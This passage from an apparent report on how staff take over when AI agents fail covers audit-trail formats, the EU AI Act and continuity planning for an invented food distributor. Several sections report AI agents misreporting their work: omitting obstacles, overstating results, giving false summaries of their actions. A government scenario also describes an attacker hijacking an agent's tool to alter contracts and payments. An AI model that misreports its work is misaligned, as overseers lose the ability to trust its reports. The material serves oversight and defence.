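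The distributor's cheddar example shows why a log should include the agent's inputs as well as its outputs. From the outputs alone, the clerk would see that the agent reserved 50 cases for the schools at 3:08. If only 48 were actually free, the clerk could not tell whether the agent had miscounted or the stock record was wrong. If the log also included the figure the agent read, 68 free, the clerk would know that the stock record was wrong. The clerk could then check the 3:01 stock correction and everything that relied on it, and leave the agent's other reservations until later.

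Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the three systems. The model located 8% of the mistakes made in the first third of a run and 52% of those made in the last third. The researchers suggest that an early mistake, such as a bad plan, may cause no visible trouble until much later. A wrong pack size entered on Monday could be similarly hard to connect with a short delivery on Thursday.

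### Rebuilding a record when the logs are gone

If the logs are missing, the agents' messages and reports may survive in somebody's inbox. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in identifying which agent wrote which parts of such text. The method slightly shifts a model's word choices as it writes, in a pattern that someone with the right key can detect later. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. The reconstructed order of the passages scored 0.91 to 0.95 for similarity to the real order.

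Performance was much worse in a test that removed every agent's identity. The method scored 22% to 24% at identifying agents, while the alternatives scored 0% to 4%. If these scores are percentages of correct answers, guessing among four agents would do about as well, though the alternatives' low scores suggest a stricter measure.

The method works only if the firm built the pattern into its agents beforehand, and even then it wouldn't help much with a takeover. The dispatcher might learn that the booking agent wrote "truck arranged for 5 a.m.", but she would still have to call the haulier to find out whether that was true. Nian and colleagues say that this kind of recovery can't replace good logging. Keeping a copy of the event log in another building would help the distributor more for the same effort.

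### How well people read traces

Very few studies have measured how quickly and accurately people can read an agent's trace. None seems to have tested dispatchers or asked readers to carry on the agent's work.

The easiest task is looking up facts. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn et al., 2026) tested eight people on what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with the researchers' display, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard that contained the same kinds of information. Layout can evidently make a large difference, although the sample was tiny and the questions indicated where to look.

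Judging whether the agent got the right answer is harder. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies. In the last, 12 employees of a large technology company checked an agent's answers to questions that required web research. Half the answers were wrong, so someone guessing would have scored 50%. The employees scored 73% with an ordinary trace and 77% with a redesigned display, and took just under four minutes per answer with either. At that speed and accuracy, someone could check the distributor's ten unconfirmed bookings in under 40 minutes, but would misjudge two or three of them.

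The redesigned display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6). The green check marks beside each requirement may have added to their confidence. These marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement could have one even if the agent had never met it.

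An earlier study by the same team compared ways of summarising a trace, using displays the researchers prepared by hand. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The questions differed between displays, so the gap is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the steps had looked reasonable. This counts against relying on an agent's one-line reasons in a takeover record. A note that the agent "chose the backup haulier because the usual one cancelled" is sensible and may be true, but it could make a tired reader less likely to notice that nobody has confirmed the truck.

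People may still catch mistakes that software misses. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed three live experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the worker agents' errors, but the ones they caught often took scientific judgement or a look at the plotted results to detect. Similarly, the clerk could doubt the 60 cases of cream without reading any trace.

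### Agents' accounts of their own work

A dispatcher with 15 orders an hour will want to read the agent's summary instead of its trace. Summaries can be wrong about simple facts. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant using an agent to order pizza added two side dishes, and the agent's log then listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. Yan and colleagues describe a coding agent that reported a setup step as missing, even though it had already opened the file that contained the step. Checking the cart or the file would have revealed the error in each case.

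The newest models have this problem too. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that in two of OpenAI's tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that two models overstated their results when writing up their attempts to invent a training method. An ordering agent that behaved this way might report that it had arranged all the school deliveries without mentioning that one haulier's website had been down.

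The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading an agent's reasoning is also becoming less useful as a check.

A summary can still help a dispatcher decide where to look first. It would be safer if each statement linked to evidence from outside the agent, so that "truck booked" linked to the haulier's confirmation. The dispatcher could then easily spot statements without a link and check them.

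### What the tools should record

An agent's tools, such as the software that sends a booking to a haulier, can record each request independently of what the agent later writes about it. Nian and colleagues describe a layer between agents and their tools that records, for each action, the tool, the full request, the result, the time and whether the layer allowed the action. It signs the entries and links each to the one before, so that later changes are detectable. The layer added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. If the distributor's agents take 240 actions an hour, the total delay is about two seconds an hour.

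The layer also blocks actions that look dangerous, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless ones. At that rate, the distributor would get about three false alarms an hour. If each takes four minutes of someone's time, they would take up 12 minutes of every hour, so the firm might want to record every action but block only a few kinds.

Tools can't record everything a dispatcher needs. A booking tool, for example, can't record what a café means by "cream" or what to do if the haulier never answers. The agent has to write these things down, and readers should be able to see that the notes come from the agent.

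| The tool records | The agent writes, under its own name |
|---|---|
| The request exactly as sent, with its number, time and account | Why it chose this haulier or product |
| The reply, or that none has arrived | What to do if no reply comes |
| The message, price or stock figure the agent read before acting | What it thinks the customer meant |
| The old and new values of every correction | Why it thought the old value was wrong |
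| Who approved the action, and at what price | What it was unsure about or couldn't do |

Tools should also produce the list of open commitments, even though an agent could easily write one. An agent that gives up halfway through an order may treat it as finished and leave it off the list. Software can build the list by comparing each order with the confirmations it should have by now. If the agent reports that the 5 a.m. school run is ready but no haulier has confirmed a truck, the run stays on the list.

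## Proposed audit trails and logging law, checked against the needs of a takeover

If the distributor designed its own format for its tools' logs, its hauliers, auditors and software suppliers would all have to learn it. Several groups have proposed common formats and principles for AI agents' logs, and the European Union has written logging into law. Almost all of this work is meant to help someone establish afterwards what an agent did and who allowed it. Some of these records would also help a dispatcher at 3:15 p.m., but others would be useless or misleading to her.

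### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) sets out the most detailed format. It is a draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but anyone can post a draft there. The draft's first page lists its status as "Standards Track", which is the status Sharif is aiming for. The IETF's page for the first version, from March, lists it as an individual submission with no intended status. The current version, dated 19 August, lapses on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

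Each record has 12 mandatory fields. Six give the record's identifier, the previous record's identifier, the time, the agent, its software version and its working session. Four more give the action's type, details and outcome, and how thoroughly the agent's identity has been verified, on a scale from another of Sharif's drafts. The last two hold a code that links the record to the previous one and a note of whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action.

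Sharif added the note about timing in August, after people who had built software on the first version pointed out that a log written entirely after the action could meet every rule without showing that a check had ever stopped anything. Sharif wanted records made before the action as evidence that checks were enforced, but they can also serve as intent records.

This rule is strict only for systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Those systems must write a record before any action that changes something outside the agent. Other systems must do so only when they refuse an action or pass a decision to a person. A distributor outside the high-risk category could follow the draft and still log each booking only after the haulier replied, leaving no record of the request it sent at 3:10.

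Sharif would let agents with little or no verified identity write their own records. For other agents, it recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through, because an agent that keeps its own log could leave things out. A gateway also helps in a takeover because it can keep running after the agent stops, so it can still record the haulier's reply if it arrives at 3:20.

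Keeping these records would take little time or storage. Sharif estimates that processing and signing a record takes about two milliseconds. If the distributor wrote two records for each of its 240 events an hour, it would have 3,840 a day. At 2,000 bytes each, the top of Sharif's typical range, a year's records would take up less than two gigabytes, so the firm could easily keep a copy in another building.

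### How hash chaining works

Sharif links the records with hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody can run the calculation backwards to get the text. Sharif uses a standard method called SHA-256, which produces 64 characters however long the text is.

The chain works like this:

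1. The software writes out record 1 in a fixed layout, so that the same contents always produce the same text.
2. It computes the hash of that text, which we can call A, and stores A in record 2.
3. It computes the hash of record 2, including the A inside it, and stores the result, B, in record 3.
4. It continues in this way to the end of the session.

Suppose record 1 shows that an agent reserved 30 cases of cheddar for a hospital, and someone later changes the 30 to 20. The hash of record 1 is no longer A, so it doesn't match the one in record 2. The forger could put the new hash in record 2, but that would change record 2's hash, which would no longer match the one in record 3. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every later link. Someone who controls the whole log can do this quickly, so Sharif also provides for digital signatures and recommends storing each session's final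 hash somewhere else.

The chain protects a record from later changes but doesn't ensure it was correct when written. If an agent misread six cases of cream as 60, the chain will preserve that error.

The chain also gives little protection at the end of the log, which is the part a dispatcher needs most. If a crash destroys the last three records, the rest of the chain still checks out, because no surviving record refers to the missing ones. A session that ends normally has a closing record, which should include the number of records, but a crashed session has none. The dispatcher therefore can't conclude from an intact chain that she has seen the last thing the agent did. Sharif recommends that monitoring software add a closing record marked "failure" after a crash, but most of the session's bookings may still have gone through.

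### The truck booking as an audit record

Just before sending the 3:10 truck request, a gateway might record it like this. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```
{
  "record_id": "9b2e64d1-7c05-4f3a-8e16-20d7c5a4f931",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-10T15:09:00Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:distributor:booking",
  "agent_version": "3.2.0",
  "session_id": "41f7a3c8-0d92-4b6e-9a57-e3c81f20b764",
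  "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "book_truck",
    "tool_server": "urn:haulier:backup",
    "parameters_hash": "5c81f0a9..."
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "trust_level": "L2",
  "record_phase": "pre_execution",
  "parent_record_id": "c6d015ea-38b7-4129-b4f0-7a92de5c1836",
  "prev_hash": "d07b3e12...",
  "recording_component": "urn:gateway:distributor:bookings"
}
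```

| Field | What the dispatcher learns from it |
|---|---|
| `record_id` | A unique number, which means something to the haulier only if the booking tool sent it too |
| `timestamp` | The request can't have left before 3:09, so she knows roughly how long it has been waiting |
| `agent_id`, `agent_version` | Which agent to stop, and whether it had recently been updated |
| `session_id`, `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` | The order of the records, and evidence that nobody altered the earlier ones |
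| `action_type`, `tool_name` | The agent was going to book a truck |
| `tool_server` (optional) | Which haulier it was contacting, but no telephone number |
| `parameters_hash` | Nothing. The type of truck, the time, the destination, the price and request number 7731 are all behind the hash |
| `outcome` | That the agent had permission to send the request, though it looks like a confirmed booking |
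| `trust_level` | How well someone had verified the agent's identity |
| `record_phase` | The gateway wrote this before the request went out, so the result is still unknown |
| `recording_component` | The gateway wrote the record, not the agent |

The outcome field is the most dangerous one for a tired reader because "success" has two meanings. It means that the action worked if the record was written afterwards, but only that the agent was allowed to go ahead if it was written beforehand. A dispatcher who sorted the log by outcome would find her unconfirmed truck among the successes. The other permitted values are "failure", "timeout", "denied" and "escalated", so a booking can't be marked as pending or unknown.

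The format requires each response to carry the number of the request it answers, so software can list unanswered requests, including the one for the truck. But that request would drop off the list as soon as the haulier's system sent an automatic "request received" message. The record of that message would contain its hash and perhaps its length. Sharif provides a plain field for the result of a sanctions check, which can be "clear" or "match", but none for whether a haulier has confirmed.

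Sharif's worked example, a £500 payment, has the same gap. An optional cost field gives the amount in plain text, but the record doesn't show who received the money. An investigator who already has a copy of the payment order can compute its hash and check that it matches, but a clerk answering a supplier's call about a missing payment has no copy to check.

The truck record would be good evidence in a later dispute, but by then the schools would have received their food or gone without. If the backup haulier charged a cancellation fee, the distributor could show that its agent had permission to send a request at 3:09, and a saved copy of the request would show what the agent had asked for.

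The distributor could improve the record within the existing format. Sharif allows extra fields in the action details, so the firm could add the 8 p.m. deadline for booking a truck. Adding request number 7731 is more doubtful, because it is part of the message to the haulier, and Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the record. The booking tool could avoid the problem by sending the `record_id` to the haulier as its request number. The `record_id` is 36 characters long, so emailing it would be better than reading it out over the telephone.

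### Why the contents are missing

Sharif leaves the contents out of the audit trail to protect privacy. Orders and bookings contain names, addresses and phone numbers, and a school's order may reveal which child has an allergy. Copies of the trail may go to auditors and regulators, and Sharif recommends keeping records from high-risk systems for at least 12 months. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), firms should hold no more personal data than they need, and people can sometimes require them to delete it.

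Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the link that follows, so Sharif proposes replacing the deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps its number, time and original hash. The tombstone's outcome is always "success", meaning the deletion worked. If the firm deleted the record of an order that was still open, anyone searching for unfinished work by outcome would miss that order.

Hashing also protects privacy less than it seems to. Suppose a request consists of a customer number, a product code and a quantity, and the distributor has 500 customers and 2,000 products and sells up to 100 cases at a time. That gives 100 million possible requests. A computer that tries a million a second can find the one that matches the hash in at most 100 seconds. Sharif doesn't require the usual defence, which is to add a long secret random value to the text before hashing it. Guessing would also be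 a poor way for staff to recover requests, because it fails if a request includes a single detail they can't guess, such as a free-text delivery note.

Privacy law doesn't require a firm to make its own orders unreadable to its staff. The GDPR even lists the ability to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident as a suitable security measure. Much of what a dispatcher needs isn't personal data. An order for "one refrigerated truck, 5 a.m., loading door 2" identifies nobody, but Sharif's ban covers it because the ban applies to all raw inputs and outputs.

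Keeping two records is probably best. Sharif allows firms to keep the raw data in a separate system with controlled access, linked to the audit trail by record number. Sharif mentions only debugging as a use for this system, but a distributor could design it for takeovers. It would hold the full text of recent requests and replies, the open commitments and the contact numbers. The firm would encrypt it and keep it where a failure of the main systems wouldn't affect it.

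Such a store can be much smaller than the audit trail. If the distributor deleted each order after ten working days, the store would hold about 3,200 orders, against about 40,000 in six months of audit records. A thief would get less, and the firm would have fewer deletion requests. The firm would still need longer-lived backups elsewhere, since PocketOS, the car rental software company, lost three months of bookings at once. Six months of hashed records would have shown that those bookings existed, but not the customers' names, which the rental clerks needed.

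Encryption can lock staff out during a failure, as the CrowdStrike outage showed when recovery keys were on crashed servers. At least two people on each shift should be able to open the store without the main network, and the firm should check regularly that they can. Because a printout can't be hacked, some firms will prefer to print the open commitments each evening and shred the pages the next day, even though anyone who walks past can read them.

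### Tracing who authorised what

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) addresses the problem of chains of agents that belong to different firms. For example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each company's log covers only its own part, so the traveller can't tell whose agent made the mistake.

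Kühlewind, who works at Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, propose that the user, the agents and the outside services each record their own part and attach a shared tracking number. They suggest four kinds of record:

- interaction records, for instructions, answers, approvals and refusals
- action records, made at the point where an action took effect
- delegation records, which show who gave whom permission to do what, and until when
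- authorisation transition records, which show each change in what an agent may do

The last two would help in a takeover. Suppose a manager approved up to £600 for the backup truck at 3:08, and the approval expires at 6 p.m. A dispatcher with those records would know that she can accept a price of £580 at 5 p.m. but needs a new approval after 6. Sharif's format can include a reference to the policy behind a decision, but not an ordered history of permissions.

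The haulier's record could help even more, since it is evidence from outside the firm. The haulier's clerk could use the shared tracking number to look up the request and see what the haulier's system did with it. But this works only if the haulier takes part. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge they have no solution for a service that refuses to record what happened, and a small haulier that takes bookings by email would probably never have the software.

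The first version, from May, was titled *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*. In September, Kühlewind and Birkholz widened it beyond AI agents and added an arrangement in which an agent sends its records to the record store of the agent it is dealing with. They warn that this requires more trust in whoever runs the stores than using an independent store would. They don't mention that the haulier would also have a copy of the distributor's half of the exchange. Such copies could be very useful after a ransomware attack.

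Still, Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their purpose as "inherently post-hoc" and exclude live use of the records from their scope. They too want tool outputs stored as hashes where possible. If the record must contain the full text, they recommend support for encrypting it so that a particular auditor can read it. The duty dispatcher could not recover an output from its hash, and she would also need a key to read the encrypted text.

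This architecture is also an individual draft. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request made to the IETF in May for a session to form a working group. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft were also proponents, and the three expected about 100 people to attend. The IETF declined the request on 6 July and gave no reason in the public history. The overlaps with several existing IETF groups listed in the proposal may have counted against it. The September revision shows that the two authors are still working on the idea, but a firm choosing software this year can't assume that its hauliers will adopt either draft.

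### What makes a record auditable

Nian and colleagues, whose recording layer added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds to each action, also define what an audit needs. Their definition has five dimensions:

- **Action recoverability:** can someone reconstruct what the agent did?
- **Lifecycle coverage:** does the record include retries, approvals, handovers and fallbacks as well as the final action?
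- **Policy checkability:** is there enough information to decide whether the agent followed a given rule?
- **Responsibility attribution:** can someone trace the action back through every agent and person involved?
- **Evidence integrity:** would anyone notice if the record had been altered?

Nian and colleagues measure the first dimension by coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity is the share of necessary details that someone can recover for each recorded action. A log that shows a database query without its search terms or results has good coverage but poor fidelity.

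The truck record, for example, includes the booking, so coverage is 100%. Suppose the dispatcher needs eight details: the haulier, the type of truck, the number of trucks, the pickup time, the pickup place, the destination, the price and the request number. She can recover only the haulier, so fidelity is 12.5%. The same record could reach the highest of Nian and colleagues' four levels of integrity, because it can be chained and signed.

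They also prove that if a rule depends on information that no relevant record contains, nobody can check the rule, however many events the log holds. The same problem arises in a takeover. Adding more records won't help the dispatcher find out when the haulier stops taking bookings if none of them has a field for it.

The five dimensions don't include time. Although Nian and colleagues measure how long it takes to detect a violation and verify a record, a slow system can still pass their test. That is reasonable for a compliance review, but if the distributor's staff needed six hours to find the truck request, the 8 p.m. deadline would have passed, even though the firm's records were fully auditable.

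The researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 agreed on broader principles for managing AI agents. Under their auditability principle, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, while it is running and afterwards. Developers should log an agent's inputs, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans it rejected, and let users inspect what it did for them. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping the records consistent.

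This asks for much more readable content than Sharif allows. The Singapore group also treats legibility as a separate principle, because people may be able to reconstruct an agent's actions without understanding them. Another principle is that people must be able to stop an agent through a mechanism the agent can't interfere with. These recommendations have no legal force and don't specify a file format. They would help the distributor write its requirements for a supplier, but two suppliers could follow them and still produce incompatible logs.

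### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but most of its rules on records and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Five of its articles are relevant to people taking over after a failure.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs have to help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't prescribe a format or require a list of unfinished work. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that supply or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

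Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people supervising the system be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system should stop in a "safe state", which the Act doesn't define. Stopping an ordering agent between sending a request and receiving the reply is not obviously safe. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The company must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

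Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy and robustness, comes closest to a continuity rule. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Such plans are optional, and a second copy of the same software could count as one. A company may therefore have a legal duty to switch an agent off but no duty under the Act to have people who can do its work.

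Sharif's account of the law is unreliable in places. Sharif writes that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but that wording comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal and isn't in the final article. Sharif's compliance checklist also includes items such as the period of each use and the database searched, which the final Act requires only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A firm whose logs follow the draft shouldn't assume that it complies with the Act.

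Sharif gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty, but amendments the EU agreed this year delay the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

Most logistics agents probably won't be high-risk even then. Annex III doesn't list taking restaurant orders, reserving cheese or booking trucks. It covers critical infrastructure only where AI serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The food supply isn't included, so an agent whose failure leaves a hospital without breakfast can fall outside the high-risk rules.

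The most likely exception is AI that manages workers. The list includes AI that assigns tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. The distributor's agent would probably be high-risk if it gave the hardest picking jobs to whoever had been fastest that week, but probably not if it gave each job to the nearest free worker. The Act could therefore require the warehouse to log how it assigns pickers but not what it promised its customers.

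### What each proposal would give the dispatcher

The table compares the proposals with the candidate contents of a takeover record. The last column applies only to high-risk systems.

| Takeover need | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz | Nian and colleagues | Singapore principles | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of orders, stock and bookings | No | No | No | Only of the agent's memory | No |
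| Log of recent events | Yes, with contents hashed | Yes, with tool outputs preferably hashed | Yes, with contents | Yes, with contents | Yes, for risks and monitoring |
| Open commitments, ranked by deadline | Unanswered requests, without deadlines | No | No | No | No |
| Intent record with a request number | Required only for high-risk systems | No | Partly, since the layer checks actions beforehand | No | No |
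| Confirmation from outside the firm | No | Yes, if the other firm takes part | No | No | No |
| Old and new values of corrections | Only as hashes | Only for permissions | If the tool's request or result includes them | If the logged inputs or outputs include them | No |
| Reason for an unusual decision | Hash of the reasoning, perhaps a policy reference | Perhaps, in interaction records | Whether a rule allowed it | Yes | No |
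| What agents have learned about customers | No | No | No | No | No |
| Who may approve what | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Names no approvers, but requires competent overseers |
| A way to stop the agents | No | No | Can block single actions | Yes | Yes |
| Staff's own access to each system | No | No | No | No | No |
| Runbook and contact numbers | No | No | No | No | Backup plan optional |
| Recent errors and work done by hand | Errors and human overrides | Human approvals and refusals | Blocked actions and approvals | Alerts about unusual behaviour | Events that may signal a risk |

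## Continuity rules and rehearsals for working without the system

None of the logging proposals would give a dispatcher a runbook, a working login or a list of which customers come first. Firms normally get these from a continuity plan written before anything fails. The established methods for writing one are based on people doing the work with help from computers, so they need some changes for a firm whose AI agents do it.

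### Building a continuity plan

ISO 22301 is the international standard for business continuity, which is a firm's ability to keep delivering during a disruption at a level it chose beforehand. According to the *Guide to the requirements of BS EN ISO 22301:2019* (2025) by ISOQAR, which certifies firms against the standard, a firm first analyses what a disruption would do to each activity, then chooses strategies, writes plans and procedures, exercises them, and evaluates the results. The invented distributor might set its level at 15 orders an hour, with hospitals and schools served first.

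NIST SP 800-34, the US federal guide by Swanson and colleagues, is narrower and deals with restoring computer systems. Its seven steps run from writing a formal policy to regularly updating the plan. In the second step, impact analysis, planners work out how long each business process could stop, what it needs to run, and what to restore first. In the guide's made-up example, an agency can go 72 hours without processing invoices but only 36 without answering inquiries. The grocery wholesaler UNFI made a similar choice when it moved food first and caught up on invoices later.

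Swanson and colleagues also separate the recovery time objective of a computer system from the maximum tolerable downtime of the process it supports. The first normally has to be shorter, because staff need time to work through what piled up. In the earlier example, where the distributor's agents fail at 6 p.m., the process can be down for five hours. The backlog grows by 25 orders an hour during the failure and shrinks by 15 an hour afterwards. If orders keep arriving all evening:

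recovery time objective = tolerable downtime × spare capacity ÷ (spare capacity + backlog growth)

That gives the firm 5 × 15 ÷ 40 hours, or just under two hours, to restore the agents. If managers want a person to check every order after the restart, and this limits the agents to 45 orders an hour, the spare capacity falls to five orders an hour and the firm has only 50 minutes. A firm that has just lost confidence in its agents will probably need longer than that to decide whether to restart them, so its plan should assume that some orders will miss the trucks.

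Swanson and colleagues describe manual work as "typically acceptable for only short-term disruptions", but the brewer Asahi had to do it for nine weeks.

### When an agent normally does the work

In an ordinary outage, the clerk who used the system the day before carries on without it. If an agent was doing the job, the clerk may not have done it for years and may have lost some of the skill. The distributor therefore has to remeasure the "15 orders an hour" in its plan from time to time.

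The impact analysis should also start from a week of the agents' tool logs rather than a list of computer systems. A list of systems would show one ordering agent, even though that agent may take orders, choose substitutes, correct stock and answer customers' questions. For each kind of action in the logs, the firm can write down who would do it by hand and how long it could wait.

ISOQAR says firms should review their arrangements after any significant change in people, processes or technology. For a firm that uses agents, a new model, tool or permission should count as such a change. If an agent gains permission to promise delivery times, for example, the runbook needs a page on finding and keeping those promises. The standard also covers the suppliers that a product depends on, which here would include the company that runs the model.

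Finally, someone has to decide when to stop trusting an agent that is still running. *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends fixed triggers so that staff don't lose time arguing. Its examples are an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, or agents being completely unavailable for five minutes.

The second trigger is sensible, but the first would miss most of the failures that matter to the distributor. Its agents handle ten orders in 15 minutes, and at least six would have to be wrong to activate the trigger. An agent that got one order in five wrong could produce 64 bad orders in a day without activating it. The software also has to detect that an order is wrong, and it may not flag 60 cases of cream as unusual. At that error rate, a clerk who checked four orders an hour against the customers' own messages would find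 a mistake about every 75 minutes. The checks would take 16 minutes an hour. The firm could then set a trigger of, say, two serious mistakes in one shift.

### Preparing for months of isolation

Some governments want operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for much longer periods without their normal connections. Under CI Fortify, a programme that began in Australia, the government's cyber security centre asked operators to be able to isolate their most important systems from all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services (ASD's ACSC, 2025). Operators should also be able to rebuild those systems completely. The main worry is sabotage by a foreign state during a crisis.

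CISA, the American cyber security agency, launched its own version in May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants operators to document how their systems work, back up important files, practise the move to manual operation, and be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months". In July the two agencies and their partners published joint advice on isolating systems. CISA (2026) describes the advice as aligned with the programme, but it refers to "an extended period" instead of a fixed one.

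Under the July advice from ASD's ACSC (2026), operators first identify the systems that a critical service can't run without and the customers that others depend on, then decide how much service each customer must get. Next they record every connection between vital systems and the outside, with its owner and emergency contacts, and build points where they can cut it. The advice warns that isolation will force staff into manual processes and interrupt links with other companies, including dispatch operators. Operators should keep a paper copy of the plan and test the isolation of all vital systems together, since testing only one or two may miss something the systems share.

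This advice is about computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. The distributor's nearest equivalents are its cold-store refrigeration and any warehouse cranes. But most AI agents depend on a model that runs on a supplier's computers, so a firm that disconnected itself would lose them at once and need people, or a model on its own machines, to do their work.

In three months the distributor receives about 20,000 orders, and its staff could handle 7,500. If a third are urgent, as in the earlier example, the staff could just manage those 6,700 or so, provided nobody fell ill or left. Most of the other 13,300 orders would go unfilled, and a business probably could not survive this for long.

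The agencies recommend disconnecting in stages, with the trigger for each stage set beforehand. In their example, an imaginary electricity company first stops remote workers from reaching its control systems, then cuts its office links, and finally disconnects everything. The distributor could also shut down its agents in stages, first stopping them from spending money or changing stock records, then from contacting anyone outside, and finally switching them off.

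Recovery can have hidden dependencies too. In *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, the law firm Crowell mentions procedures that rely on a licensing server or the business network. For instance, if the distributor's warehouse program checks its licence online whenever it starts, a clean backup won't run on an isolated computer.

### The six agencies on AI agents

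*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote the guide, which CISA (2026) released on 1 May. This advice seems to rule out many uses that logistics firms now report, such as agents that make commitments to customers without approval.

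One of their scenarios is close to logistics. An organisation has an agent that approves purchases and writes to vendors. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and never reviews this access after launch. Other agents come to trust whatever the purchasing agent produces. An attacker then takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions all came from a trusted agent's account.

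A buyer who took over after this attack could not use the logs to separate good payments from bad ones. Hash chains and signatures wouldn't help, since nobody altered the log entries after they were written. She would have to compare contracts with the suppliers' copies and payments with what suppliers had delivered. If the distributor had made 200 payments since the attack and each took ten minutes to check, that would take about 33 hours. She could start with payments to new or changed bank accounts.

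The agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Organisations should sort an agent's actions by impact and by how easily someone can undo them, and require a person's approval for high-impact ones. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and hand the decision to a person. Agents should not be able to write to their own logs, and logs should record the results of their tool use in a form people can read. The Agent Audit Trail draft conflicts with this last recommendation because it hashes those results, so people can't read them.

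They also recommend a way to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. This is useful before a restart, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. ASD's ACSC (2026) gave an example in August, after a news report about an assistant that booked gym classes in Australia. The assistant had removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. An agent at the distributor could similarly take a small shop's reserved cheese for a larger customer.

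Whether staff can undo an action also depends on when they try. A purchase order scheduled to go out at 6 p.m. is easy to delete at 5. By 7 the supplier may have accepted it, and by midnight the goods may be on a truck. The list of open commitments could therefore show the last time staff can cancel each one cheaply and the last time they can still fix it.

The guide has much less on who does the work after an agent stops. The agencies tell organisations to test their plans for containing and recovering from a compromised agent, but a firm could do that and still have no staff who can take orders while the agent is down.

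### What to keep on paper or offline

AWS deals with the manual work more directly. It warns that the most common and most dangerous mistake is storing emergency instructions in a system that fails along with the agents, and it advises against procedures that only one or two people know how to carry out. AWS sells services for running agents, so it has a commercial reason to make their failures sound manageable, and it offers no evidence that its advice works. Still, the contents it suggests are sensible, and the table adapts them to the distributor.

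| Document | What the dispatcher needs from it | What puts it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Runbook | When to start, the steps for each job, how long they should take, and when the agents may resume | New software, suppliers or rules |
| Contacts | Direct numbers for customers, hauliers, the hosting company and the model supplier, with a second person at each | Staff changes |
| Credentials | An emergency login for every system, and any recovery keys | New passwords, expired accounts |
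| Authority | Who may stop the agents, refuse orders and approve spending, with deputies | Holidays and resignations |
| Customer priorities | Who comes first, the least each can manage with, and any allergies | New contracts, school holidays |

The credentials are the hardest to store safely, because anyone who finds them can use them. A sealed envelope in a locked cabinet on site is a reasonable compromise if the firm changes the passwords whenever someone opens the envelope. Each login should give only the access that manual work requires.

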